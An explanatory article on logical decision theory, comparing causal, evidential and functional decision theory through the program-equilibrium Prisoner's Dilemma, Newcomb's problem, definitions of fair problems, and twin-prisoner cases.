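# Logical decision theory and judging agents by their outputs or by their internals

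## Responding to what an agent does and to how it works

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, and game theory extends it to cases where the result also depends on what other agents choose. In both subjects, an agent may know a good deal about its counterpart. A company can read another company's bylaws before signing a deal, and a computer program can receive another program's code before it moves. An agent with this knowledge can respond to what its counterpart does and also to how its counterpart works, rewarding or punishing it for the way it chooses its actions.

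The difference between responding to what an agent does and responding to how it works matters for logical decision theory (LDT). Its defenders hold that an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its own decision procedure, and they test this idea on problems where only the agent's outputs affect its payoff. A counterpart who can look inside the agent may also respond to how it produces those outputs. Whether such agents cooperate, and which of them lose out, depends on distinctions that are easy to confuse.

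### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, once and without communicating, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs, with the row player's number first:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

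If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets −1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Defection yields exactly 1 more in either case, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperation. The same reasoning applies to the column player, so both defect and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of actions from which neither player gains by changing alone. It matters that the game is one-shot, because endless repetition would allow cooperative equilibria in which players can punish a defector in later rounds.

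A premise of the dominance argument is that the other player's action stays fixed while the row player's action varies. Much of the dispute between the theories below is about whether, and when, an agent may make this assumption.

### Three theories of choice

Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that an agent should weigh the value of each possible outcome by how probable that outcome is if the agent takes the act. They disagree about what "if" means here. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a web article written in LDT's defence, illustrates two readings with a standard pair of sentences. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is about what to believe on learning that Oswald didn't do it. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is about what would have happened if the past had been the same up to Oswald's decision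 and he had then decided differently. Someone who knows that Kennedy was shot can accept the first sentence and doubt the second.

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the second reading. The value of an act a is the sum, over outcomes o, of U(o) × P(o would follow if the agent did a), where U is the agent's utility and P is a probability. When it evaluates an act, the agent holds fixed everything the act does not cause. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that includes the counterpart's choice, so a CDT agent accepts the dominance argument and defects.

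Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the first. The value of a is the sum of U(o) × P(o | a), with the act treated as evidence about the world, and the agent picks the act that would be the best news. Say an EDT agent thinks that its counterpart will make the same choice as itself with probability p, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is then worth 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, and defecting is worth 3(1 − p). Cooperation wins once p is above two thirds. The usual complaint is that good news is not the same as good results. Arbital's example supposes that toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection carried by cats, makes infected people fonder of cats. A vet certifies that the cat in front of you is clean, so petting it cannot infect you, but anyone who saw you do it would think you 10% more likely to be infected already. An EDT agent leaves the cat alone. (Some versions of EDT escape this sort of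 verdict, for instance by letting the agent notice its own fondness first, after which the petting is no further news.)

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories. Arbital's *Logical decision theories* gives their common principle as "Decide as though you determine the logical output of your decision algorithm." An agent's reasoning is a procedure, and other things in the world may depend on the same procedure, such as a copy of the agent or someone who has worked out in advance what the agent will conclude. An LDT agent considers what would follow from each possible output of the procedure, letting everything that depends on the procedure vary together. So it pets the cat, since the infection does not depend on how it reasons. It cooperates with a counterpart who reasons exactly as it does, but defects against a stone with the word "cooperate" on it. Timeless decision theory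 gets this result by adding logical facts to an ordinary causal model. Updateless theories choose whole policies, which are rules from observations to actions. Functional decision theory (FDT), set out in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), treats the choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function.

### Source, output, behaviour

"How an agent works" is vague when the agent is a person. It becomes exact when the agent is a program. A program's source is its text, or more broadly its internal structure. Its output is the action it returns on a particular input. Its behaviour is the full table of outputs over all possible inputs. Here are two programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of which receives its opponent's source and returns an action:

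```
def A(opponent_source):
    return C

def B(opponent_source):
    if 7 * 13 == 91:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Program A is the simplest case of a constant program, one that ignores its input. It is known in the literature as CooperateBot, and the program that always returns D is known as DefectBot. Program B does a calculation first, but since 7 times 13 is 91, it also returns C for every input. The two programs behave the same despite having different source code.

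An extensional response depends only on behaviour, so it treats A and B alike, while an intensional response depends on how the behaviour comes about and may treat them differently. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) formalises this distinction. In the paper, two programs are behaviourally equivalent if Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, proves that they act alike on every input. A "behavioral agent" is one that provably gives the same answer to any two equivalent programs. This equivalence is a little stricter than acting alike in fact, since two programs could agree on every input without the axioms being strong enough to prove it.

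A counterpart's behaviour also includes outputs other than the one an agent is about to face. Before cooperating, the agent might want to know what its counterpart would do to some third program. Responding to that is still extensional, because the response depends on what the counterpart outputs, though for a different input.

### What an agent sees and what its response depends on

What an agent can see of its counterpart can differ from what its response depends on, so an agent with access to its counterpart's source code isn't necessarily responding to that code.

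An agent may know nothing about its particular counterpart, have test results from watching it play or querying it as a black box, or hold its full source. In the last case, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the counterpart an open-source agent. Duclaux and colleagues give each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. This can range from a distribution that is the same for every opponent, and so carries no information, to one that puts all its weight on the actual opponent. Signals between these extremes can carry information about source code or behaviour. In one of their set-ups, the signal reflects how much editing would turn one program's source into another's, and in another it reflects how many opponents the two programs treat differently.

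Even when an agent can read its counterpart's full source, whether it responds to the text or only to the output depends on its own rule. One agent might compare the counterpart's text with its own, character by character, and cooperate only if they match, so its response depends on the text. Another might run the counterpart's source and copy the output. It uses the source only to obtain that output, so it treats A and B identically. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) count it in favour of one such program that it can deal with opponents that are not very interpretable, which makes sense if the program never has to understand them.

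An agent can also read its counterpart's source code, look for a proof that the counterpart will cooperate, and cooperate if it finds one. Such an agent is harder to classify. Barasz and colleagues show that with no limit on the length of the proof, a large class of these agents is behavioural in their sense. Critch and colleagues point out that with a limit, an opponent made of "spaghetti code" may cooperate and still get no reward, because the search ends before it reaches a proof. A tidy program with the same behaviour would have been rewarded. The agent's response then depends on what it can prove about the behaviour, and the way the source is written affects what it can prove.

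An agent's response can depend only on what the agent has access to. An agent that sees only test results cannot respond to its counterpart's text or untested behaviour. As Duclaux and colleagues observe, it will fail to detect a counterpart that acts well on the test inputs and badly elsewhere. The reliability of judging by outputs therefore depends on which outputs are tested.

### The environment and the other player

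A second confusion is about who is judging the agent. Decision theorists in the LDT tradition call a problem fair when its payoffs depend on the agent's choices or policy and not on the algorithm behind them. This is a condition on the environment, and the payoff table above meets it because two agents that both cooperate get 2 each, whatever led them to cooperate.

The opponent may follow a quite different rule. Barasz and colleagues note that for any program X there is an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Such an opponent could play X and then a copy of X with one extra blank line. If X cooperates against this opponent, X gets −1 and the copy gets 2. If X defects, X gets 0 and the copy gets 3. The copy gets three more points in either case because the opponent distinguishes between the two programs, even though the payoff table is the same for both.

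Conversely, the players can be extensional when the environment is not. This would happen in a tournament that deducts a point for every line of code, if the competing programs respond only to each other's actions.

The opponent is part of X's environment, so an LDT theorist can fairly describe the match as rigged against X. Arbital counts a problem as fair for FDT if it depends only on how the agent is disposed to behave in any situation, and on no other aspect of its code. For the proof-based theories in the LDT family, the same article also allows payoffs to depend on what others can prove about the agent. These are reasonable ways to decide which losses count against a theory, but an agent that expects to meet opponents who read the text of its code still has to plan for them.

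### The program game

The standard model for such meetings is the program game. Two players each submit a program. Each program receives the other's source and returns C or D, and the players collect the payoffs from the table. If player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, player 1 receives u₁(p(q), q(p)), where p(q) is p's output given q's source and u₁ is player 1's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A program that never halts has no output, so a definition of the game must either admit only programs that halt on each other or assign a default output. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows both and gives D as an example of a default. It also gives programs access to their own source, which is only a convenience, since a programmer can write a program that reproduces its own text.

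The designers choose programs, and the programs then choose actions. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither designer can gain by replacing their own. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, though others had studied the set-up in the 1980s. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If both designers submit DefectBot, neither gains by switching, because any replacement gets 0 or −1. But the dominance argument no longer works for the designers' choice of program, because it assumed the other side's action was fixed. Each program takes the other as input, so replacing one may change the other's action.

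A designer can accept all of this and remain a strict causal theorist, since the submitted text really does cause the opponent's response. Cooperation in a program game is therefore not, by itself, evidence for LDT. The theories disagree about what an agent should do in the middle of play when it faces a program that cooperates exactly when the agent will. According to Arbital, the CDT agent defects because the opponent may already have moved and nothing the agent does now can affect it. The LDT agent cooperates and gets 2. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) describes the program-game literature as taking the point of view of the designers, the principals who set policies. Applying an argument about designers to an agent's choice in the middle of play requires a further step.

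Three tests apply to any program in such a game. The first is to find which opponents it cooperates with, reaching the outcome where each player gets 2. The result has to be a list of opponents, because a program that cooperates with its own copy may cooperate with no other program.

The second test is whether a program can be exploited. A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates while its opponent defects, which would give it −1. Suppose two deterministic programs cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so each player gets 2. A player who switches programs can do better only by getting 3, which requires defecting while the opponent cooperates. So the pair is a program equilibrium exactly when no available program can exploit either member. Two CooperateBots fail this condition because DefectBot can get 3 against either of them. We can also test whether a program exploits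 CooperateBot by defecting against it to get 3.

The third test is robustness. Cooperation between two programs is robust if it survives every rewriting of either program that leaves its behaviour unchanged. Equilibrium does not guarantee this. If one player adds a blank line and the other program responds by defecting, the first player loses at least 2 points, so adding the line is an unprofitable deviation, which equilibrium allows. Two programs can therefore be in equilibrium even if a typing error would lead them both to defect.

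## Newcomb's predictor and the rule of alphabetical order

In a program game, each side acts with access to the other's source code. Newcomb's problem is simpler, because one side has already moved and only the other still has a choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and decision theorists have argued about it since the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis in 1969.

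In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if she predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if she predicted two-boxing. She has since gone away, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box.

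If the predictor is equally reliable with both kinds of agent, the average takings are:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The predictor doesn't need to be nearly this accurate. If she is right with probability p, one-boxers average $1,000,000p and two-boxers average $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − p), so one-boxers average more when p is above 50.05%.

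Causal decision theorists accept these averages and take both boxes anyway. Let q be the probability that box B is already full. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever q is. This is the same dominance argument as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An EDT agent takes only box B, because doing so is strong evidence that the box is full. An LDT agent also takes only box B, because the predictor has already worked out what the agent's decision procedure will return. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

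The predictor may well need to study the agent's brain or source code to make her prediction, but the payment depends only on the output she predicts. Someone who one-boxes after a week of careful thought and someone who one-boxes because they dislike transparent boxes both find the million, provided she can predict them equally well.

### A problem that pays for the method

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) contrasts Newcomb's problem with his Alphabetical Box dilemma. The opaque box is box A, and the predictor puts a million dollars in it only if she believes that the agent will choose by alphabetical order. An agent who takes A because "A" comes first gets the million. An agent who takes A because it calculates that A has the higher expected payoff finds the box empty. The two agents have the same output but different payoffs, so the payment is intensional.

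In a harsher version, a superintelligence watches the agent's thoughts and will kill her daughter unless she chooses alphabetically. If the agent can rewrite her own code, she should. Yudkowsky has her add an exception for a choice between two labelled boxes during one particular hour in 2109. She then chooses alphabetically in that case and maximises expected utility in all others.

He concludes that this creates a problem for his own side. LDT's defenders often point out that a CDT agent who saw Newcomb's problem coming would want to change her decision procedure. But a large enough bribe or threat can make anyone want to change their procedure, without showing that the old one was flawed. The complaint against CDT therefore needs a rule for which problems count as a fair test.

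### The two definitions of 2010

Yudkowsky states his rule in terms of a problem's mechanism, the step-by-step procedure that computes what each agent receives. A problem is action-determined if its mechanism refers to nothing about the agent except actions the agent has already taken. A button that pays $10 when someone presses it is action-determined, but Newcomb's problem isn't, because the predictor fills the box before the agent acts.

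A problem is decision-determined if its mechanism depends on the agent only through her "decision-type", which is the choice she makes on some decision she actually faces in the problem's past or future. Newcomb's problem uses the agent's decision-type twice, once when the predictor fills the box and again when the agent takes what she has chosen. The mechanism can also involve chance. If the predictor fills box B for one-boxers only 90% of the time, the problem is still decision-determined, although some people who act alike will receive different amounts. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, since an action already taken reveals the type of choice the agent makes.

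He looks at the mechanism because the record of past payments can mislead. Suppose everyone who has taken vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who has taken vaccine B was ill for a month. This record looks like a payoff table with one row per action. But suppose also that there are two genotypes, that B makes people with the second genotype ill for only a day, and that by coincidence none of them has ever taken it. The outcome then depends on genotype as well as vaccine, and people with the second genotype who know this would be foolish to choose A.

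The original Newcomb's problem fails this standard. Nozick specified in a footnote that the predictor leaves box B empty if she foresees the agent deciding by a coin flip. Someone who takes only box B because a coin came up heads therefore does worse than someone who reasoned their way to the same act. Yudkowsky drops the footnote and assumes the predictor is just as reliable with agents who flip coins.

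No agent can systematically beat a CDT agent on action-determined problems. For the wider class of decision-determined problems, Yudkowsky constructs an agent called Gloria, who lists what each decision-type receives and makes the decision whose type receives the most. No agent can systematically beat Gloria on these problems if she fully knows the mechanism, but this is nearly true by definition. The harder task is to find a general decision theory that prescribes the same decisions as Gloria makes on these problems and also works when the agent knows less.

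A causal theorist can accept all of this and say that action-determined problems are the proper test, since an agent should be judged only on what she has done. Yudkowsky grants that this sounds fair, but he argues for the wider class using Derek Parfit's story of a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. Rescuing him would cost a selfish driver $20 in food and petrol, and she will do it only if she expects him to pay her $100 once they reach town. If she can read his character, whether she rescues him depends on what he will do afterwards. She wants the $80 profit and isn't rewarding irrationality or taking any interest in how he thinks.

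Drivers like this exist, and their predictions only have to be slightly better than chance to matter. If a Newcomb predictor is right 50.01% of the time, two-boxing is still the better choice, but its average advantage is $800, not the $1,000 that a CDT agent calculates. If the agent were choosing an amount of money, an error of that kind would change the choice. Yudkowsky also concedes that a real hitchhiker's problem is only approximately decision-determined. Some people may blush more than others because of how they reason, and the driver would then be responding to how they reason as well as to what they will do.

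### Payment for a choice in some other dilemma

Later LDT writing defines "fair" both broadly and narrowly. Arbital's broad definition covers even what the agent would do in situations that never arise. In the 2017 FDT paper, Yudkowsky and Soares use the word more narrowly, informally calling a problem fair when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand.

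One of their own examples separates the two wordings. A mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the people she visits never face that problem. A CDT agent gets the million and an FDT agent gets nothing, so CDT does better. Under the broad wording this is a fair problem, because the payment depends only on the agent's policy. Under the 2017 wording it is unfair, because the payment depends on behaviour in a different dilemma. The 2010 definition also excludes it, because the agent never faces the decision that earns the money.

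| Problem | Action-determined (2010) | Decision-determined (2010) | Fair, broad wording | Fair, 2017 wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 for pressing a button | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Newcomb's problem | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A million for would-be two-boxers who never meet the boxes | no | no | yes | no |
| The Alphabetical Box | no | no | no | no |

The broad wording makes more sense for a theory that chooses one policy for everything the agent might meet. Say such an agent expects to meet this mind reader once and Newcomb's predictor once, and that the mind reader never errs. A policy of one-boxing earns nothing from the mind reader and $990,000 on average from the boxes. A policy of two-boxing earns $1,000,000 and then $11,000, for a total of $1,011,000, so the agent should be a two-boxer. An agent who takes up each dilemma separately never makes this comparison, and it would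 be odd to hold her to a standard that assumes she does. (If the two meetings form a single problem, the 2010 definition admits it, and Gloria takes both boxes as well.)

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered in 1978, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. They accepted that one-boxers leave with the money, and concluded that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will be rich.

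The philosopher James Joyce gave the same defence in 1999 through two characters, Irene, who refuses the extra thousand, and Rachel, who takes it. Rachel admits that she would have been better off as the type of person who refuses. She says this is a wish for the options Irene had, and doesn't commit her to thinking Irene chose well.

David Lewis, also a two-boxer, asked in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) whether anyone could turn the taunt against EDT. He imagined a predictor who fills the box for people who will do whatever EDT calls irrational. The story contradicts itself, because once the predictor has convincingly announced that she pays in advance for a certain choice, making that choice is good news and EDT recommends it. To make EDT lose, she would have to pay for something about the agent other than its choice, as the alphabetical predictor does.

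Yudkowsky and Soares reply to Gibbard and Harper that Newcomb's predictor punishes agents for two-boxing, whatever their reasons, and not for being rational. They would agree that the predictor was being unfair if she scanned an agent's brain, found CDT in it and withheld the money for that. They distinguish a complaint about the decision procedure, which an agent perhaps can't help having, from a complaint about the act, which is surely up to the agent. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in the 2010 paper, where he says that Rachel only needs to belong to the class of people who take one box, for any reason, to get the million, and doesn't need Irene's genes or theory.

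They add that "this problem rewards irrationality" is a fine explanation when there is separate evidence that the winning rule is bad. There is plenty of such evidence against alphabetical order, which gives poor results in most other dilemmas, and some against EDT, which fails in cases like the clean cat. But if the only evidence that one-boxing is irrational is that it violates CDT, the explanation is circular.

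This answers the charge that the predictor is biased against a method, but it doesn't show that two-boxing is a mistake. Gibbard and Harper can agree that the predictor pays for a predicted act regardless of the reasons for it, and still hold that the act is irrational. LDT calls a problem fair if people who choose alike face the same terms, while a causal theorist wants to know whether the people being compared faced the same boxes.

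### Equal opportunities

*Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (Wells 2019, *Mind*) develops that causal defence. Wells starts by refining the argument for one-boxing. EDT maximises the average return on an act, so nobody can simply assume that rational agents do the same. A better version of the argument is that one-boxers end up richer, and the best explanation is that they choose more rationally.

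Wells attacks this explanation with a problem called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the person in charge of box B fills it if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is richer, yet Blue gives up $1,000 a month and Green could not have done better. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor works by scanning for a neural property E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. The money again goes to people with a certain trait, and two-boxers are poor because box B is rarely full when they choose.

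Whether the comparison works depends on what E is. If E only tends to accompany one-boxing, as blue eyes might, the mechanism refers to a trait, so the problem isn't decision-determined. Someone who has E and takes both boxes leaves with $1,001,000. An FDT agent who knew this would also take both boxes, since FDT treats such a trait like a gene or a lesion. But if E is part of the reasoning that leads to one-boxing, the agent can't keep E and reason her way to taking both boxes. Scanning for E is then how the predictor works out her output.

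A test that Yudkowsky and Soares use on a related problem shows that Bluecomb and Newcomb's problem differ even by causal standards. Suppose that, before anyone fills the boxes, a CDT agent is offered a binding commitment to take only box B. In Bluecomb she should refuse, because the commitment costs her $1,000 and doesn't change her eye colour. In Newcomb's problem she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it, because it raises her average payoff from $11,000 to $990,000. Wells can accept this, because the commitment is an earlier decision with its own effects, and he is asking what to do once the box is full or empty. He counts everything that an agent's present act doesn't cause as part of her circumstances, so two agents have equal opportunities only if their boxes are equally likely to be full. LDT's defenders require only that the same choice would have given either agent the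 same odds.

Wells then offers a case in which, he says, opportunities really are equal and EDT does worse. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has guessed which she will do and set a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor guessed "free", and off if it holds the invoice and the predictor guessed "pay". In the other two cases, a second coin determines the light. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

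Suppose the predictor is perfect and an EDT agent sees that the light is on. If she pays for the box, the predictor must have foreseen it, and when it predicts payment, the light is on only if the box holds the cheque. Paying therefore guarantees a gain of $3,000. Taking the box free leaves a one-in-three chance of the invoice and an expected gain of about $2,667, so she pays. If the light is off, taking the box free means a certain loss of $4,000, while paying has an expected loss of about $3,667, so she also pays. She can foresee that looking at the light would lead her to pay $3,000 for nothing, so she spends $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box free, and loses an average of $1,000 a round. A CDT agent looks, takes the box free whether the light is on or off, and gains an average of $1,000.

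The case is an objection to EDT, but not to LDT agents who one-box. The coin alone determines what is in the box, so no policy can average more than $1,000, and an agent can reach that average by looking and then taking the box for free. An agent who chooses by policy can therefore one-box in Newcomb's problem and still do as well as the CDT agent here.

Arif Ahmed defended EDT in the same journal, in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*. He denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which the claim about EDT is true. He argues that Wells's example could be read as any of four problems, and that in each of them followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT. He also claims to have a case in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT but end up poorer.

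In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) rejects the idea that two-boxers never had a chance at the million. The paper adapts a thought experiment from the free will literature, in which Black stands ready to intervene if Jones is about to make the wrong choice. In Ahmed's version, Jones can press M for nothing or O for $1,000. A certain brain pattern must occur before Jones can decide to press M. If a chip detects the pattern, Black changes the machine so that either button pays an extra million. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones could have pressed M, and that Black made sure he couldn't press M without getting the million, so Jones had an opportunity to get it.

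Ahmed says the argument depends on accepting that Black's readiness to step in removes an opportunity. He considers the objection that Jones never had the brain pattern and so could not have pressed M at all. This objection raises a problem for a two-boxer who makes it, because if Jones couldn't press M, it is hard to see what choice a theory of rationality could judge.

These arguments have not produced agreement. Adam Bales argues in *Richness and rationality* that the question about riches leads only to deadlock. Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, who defend FDT, note in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that philosophers disagree about the right answer to Newcomb's problem, so they build their case on other dilemmas where they expect intuitions to be more uniform.

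### What the FDT paper claims

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more modest claim about fair problems than the one-boxer's taunt. They accept that no decision theory does best in every setting, since anyone can invent a problem that punishes a particular procedure. They say that FDT appears to be superior to CDT and EDT on fair problems, and that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem where FDT does worse than a rival. They offer no proof that no such problem exists.

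"Functional Decision Theory" does not formally define fairness. It says there may be a general-purpose decision theory that matches or beats every rival on fair problems, if fairness can be made precise. One obstacle it mentions is a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. That agent always loses, even though the game's outcome depends only on what players do.

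## The twin prisoners and the two calculators

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent has to form a view of her counterpart, as the predictor does of the agent in Newcomb's problem. The FDT paper opens with a version in which the counterpart is the agent's perfect psychological twin. The two are in separate rooms and can't communicate, and each must choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The payoffs match those in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the million in box B, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

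### Three rules for one dilemma

Yudkowsky and Soares write EDT, CDT and FDT as three versions of one rule. Let V be the value of the outcome to the agent, and E its expected value. For each available act a, she works out one of these quantities, and she takes the act for which it is highest:

- EDT: E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)
- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here x is whatever the agent has observed. The "do" in the last two rules comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. The agent starts with a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. She sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. A CDT agent sets the variable for her physical act, while an FDT agent sets the variable for what her decision procedure returns, given her probabilities P, her graph G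 and x. The FDT agent's graph needs arrows for logical dependence as well as for causes.

The twins observe nothing before they choose, so x drops out. No arrow leads from the CDT agent's act to her twin's, so she finds, as in Newcomb's problem, that the dominant choice pays $1,000 more. Here that choice is to defect, whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets $1,000.

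For the EDT agent, cooperating would be evidence that her twin cooperates too. She compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates.

In the FDT agent's graph, arrows lead from FDT(P, G) to her act and to her twin's. Her procedure returns C, because setting the variable to C makes both cooperate and gets her $1,000,000, while setting it to D makes both defect and gets her $1,000.

The EDT and FDT agents compare the same two sums, but the EDT agent's comparison depends on what she already expects to do. If she is certain that she will defect, she gives cooperating probability zero and can't condition on it. Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT then leaves cooperation out, so she defects. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that EDT has this consequence, because he doesn't see why an option with an undefined value should lose to one with a defined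 value. The FDT agent avoids the issue because she can set a variable to C however unlikely she thinks C is.

### A counterpart that always cooperates

Now replace the twin with CooperateBot. Nothing the agent's procedure returns makes any difference to it, so her graph has no arrow from FDT(P, G) to CooperateBot's move. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,001,000, so she defects. The same method works for DefectBot and for a contrary twin, who works out what the agent's procedure returns and does the opposite:

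| Counterpart | Its move if the agent's procedure returns C | Its move if the procedure returns D | FDT agent's choice | She gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin | C | D | C | $1,000,000 |
| CooperateBot | C | C | D | $1,001,000 |
| DefectBot | D | D | D | $1,000 |
| Contrary twin | D | C | D | $1,001,000 |

The twin, CooperateBot and the contrary twin all end up cooperating, but the FDT agent cooperates only with the twin. A player who saw only their moves could not tell which of them to cooperate with. She needs both middle columns of the table, one of which always describes something that doesn't happen.

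This makes her response intensional. Suppose a program T ignores its input, calculates what the agent's procedure returns when she faces T, and returns the same thing. The answer is C, so T always returns C and behaves exactly like CooperateBot. The two differ only in the way programs A and B did earlier, when one multiplied 7 by 13 before cooperating. Yet an FDT agent who knows how each program works cooperates with T, which gets $1,000,000, and defects against CooperateBot, which gets nothing. Unlike the alphabetical predictor, the FDT agent isn't trying to reward anyone's reasoning, but a designer choosing between T and CooperateBot would still have to take her response into account.

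Learning her twin's move can change the agent's choice. Suppose someone tells her, but not her twin, that the twin has cooperated. Under the rule, she now sets FDT(P, G, "twin cooperated"), while her twin's move came from FDT(P, G), with no observation. Unless another arrow joins these two variables, she can set hers to D without changing her twin's move, so she defects and gets $1,001,000. The twins' choices vary together only if they have the same procedure and the same information.

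### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares explain subjunctive dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too. Neither affects the other, and they may differ in design, but both displays depend on the sum. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. An error in one calculator, such as one caused by a cosmic ray, would weaken the connection without removing it.

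The calculators would agree even without a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share some history, so the paper puts them on different sides of the universe, where humans and aliens have discovered arithmetic independently. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator displays would have written a different number if the display had been different. Coincidence is not subjunctive dependence. A calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo may both be pink, but if the one in Paris had been green, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

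*Cheating Death in Damascus* describes several implementations of one function as having identical results "even counterfactually". An FDT agent assumes this about her twin, and it is the basis of the complaint against CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when a CDT agent imagines changing her act while her twin's stays fixed, it is like imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 while 6288 + 1048 is still 7336. Arbital makes the same point with the number 91. If you must imagine that 91 is prime, you should at least imagine that it is prime every time, rather than only on some occasions.

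Schwarz denies that causal theorists imagine anything impossible. When they consider what would happen if you took one box, they imagine your decision function returning "one box". That is a good answer for a single agent, but it is harder to apply to twins. If the agent's function returns C in the imagined case while her twin still defects, then either the same function has returned two different outputs or the prisoners are no longer twins. A causal theorist can accept that they are no longer twins. As Arbital concedes, she can say that she is only imagining a change in a physical variable and isn't thinking about algorithms. The disagreement is then about which imagined cases should guide a choice, and the calculator example doesn't settle that.

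### When two systems compute the same function

Subjunctive dependence is defined in terms of two systems computing the same function. This could mean that they run the same algorithm, give equal outputs on every input, or give equal outputs on the input at hand.

Requiring the same algorithm is too strict, because the two calculators may differ in design. In the discussion *I want to review FDT; are my criticisms legitimate* on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter says that a decision theory should recognise when two quite different algorithms are functionally equivalent. Requiring only equal outputs on the current input is too loose, because CooperateBot would then count as computing the agent's function whenever she cooperated.

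A near-twin causes trouble even for the seemingly more promising criterion of equal outputs on every input. Suppose the near-twin follows the agent's procedure in every decision except this one, which she makes by a fixed habit. The two might agree on a thousand test problems. If the agent uses FDT and knows about the habit, she defects, because her procedure's output here doesn't affect the near-twin's move. She gets $1,001,000 if the habit is to cooperate and $1,000 if it is to defect. If she mistakes the near-twin for a real twin and cooperates, she gets $1,000,000 or nothing. When the habit is to cooperate, this mistake makes the two agree on every input, including this one, even though the agent could have defected and gained another $1,000.

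In the reverse case, a stranger decides everything else by astrology but leaves this one choice to a copy of the agent's procedure. The two disagree on almost every input, yet the FDT agent should cooperate. So equal outputs on every input are neither sufficient nor necessary for dependence. Dependence is a matter of how the counterpart's output on this input would change if the agent's function returned something else on it. But that is what "subjunctive dependence" means, so "computing the same function" doesn't define it in simpler terms.

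The agent may be unsure whether her counterpart is a real twin or a near-twin. Let q be the probability that it is a real twin, and suppose that a near-twin's move is fixed. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000q − $1,000 more than defecting, whatever the fixed move is. With these stakes, she should cooperate if q is above 0.1%. With the smaller payoffs used earlier (2, −1, 3 and 0), q would have to be above one third. Evidence from other problems can therefore justify cooperation even though it can't rule out a near-twin.

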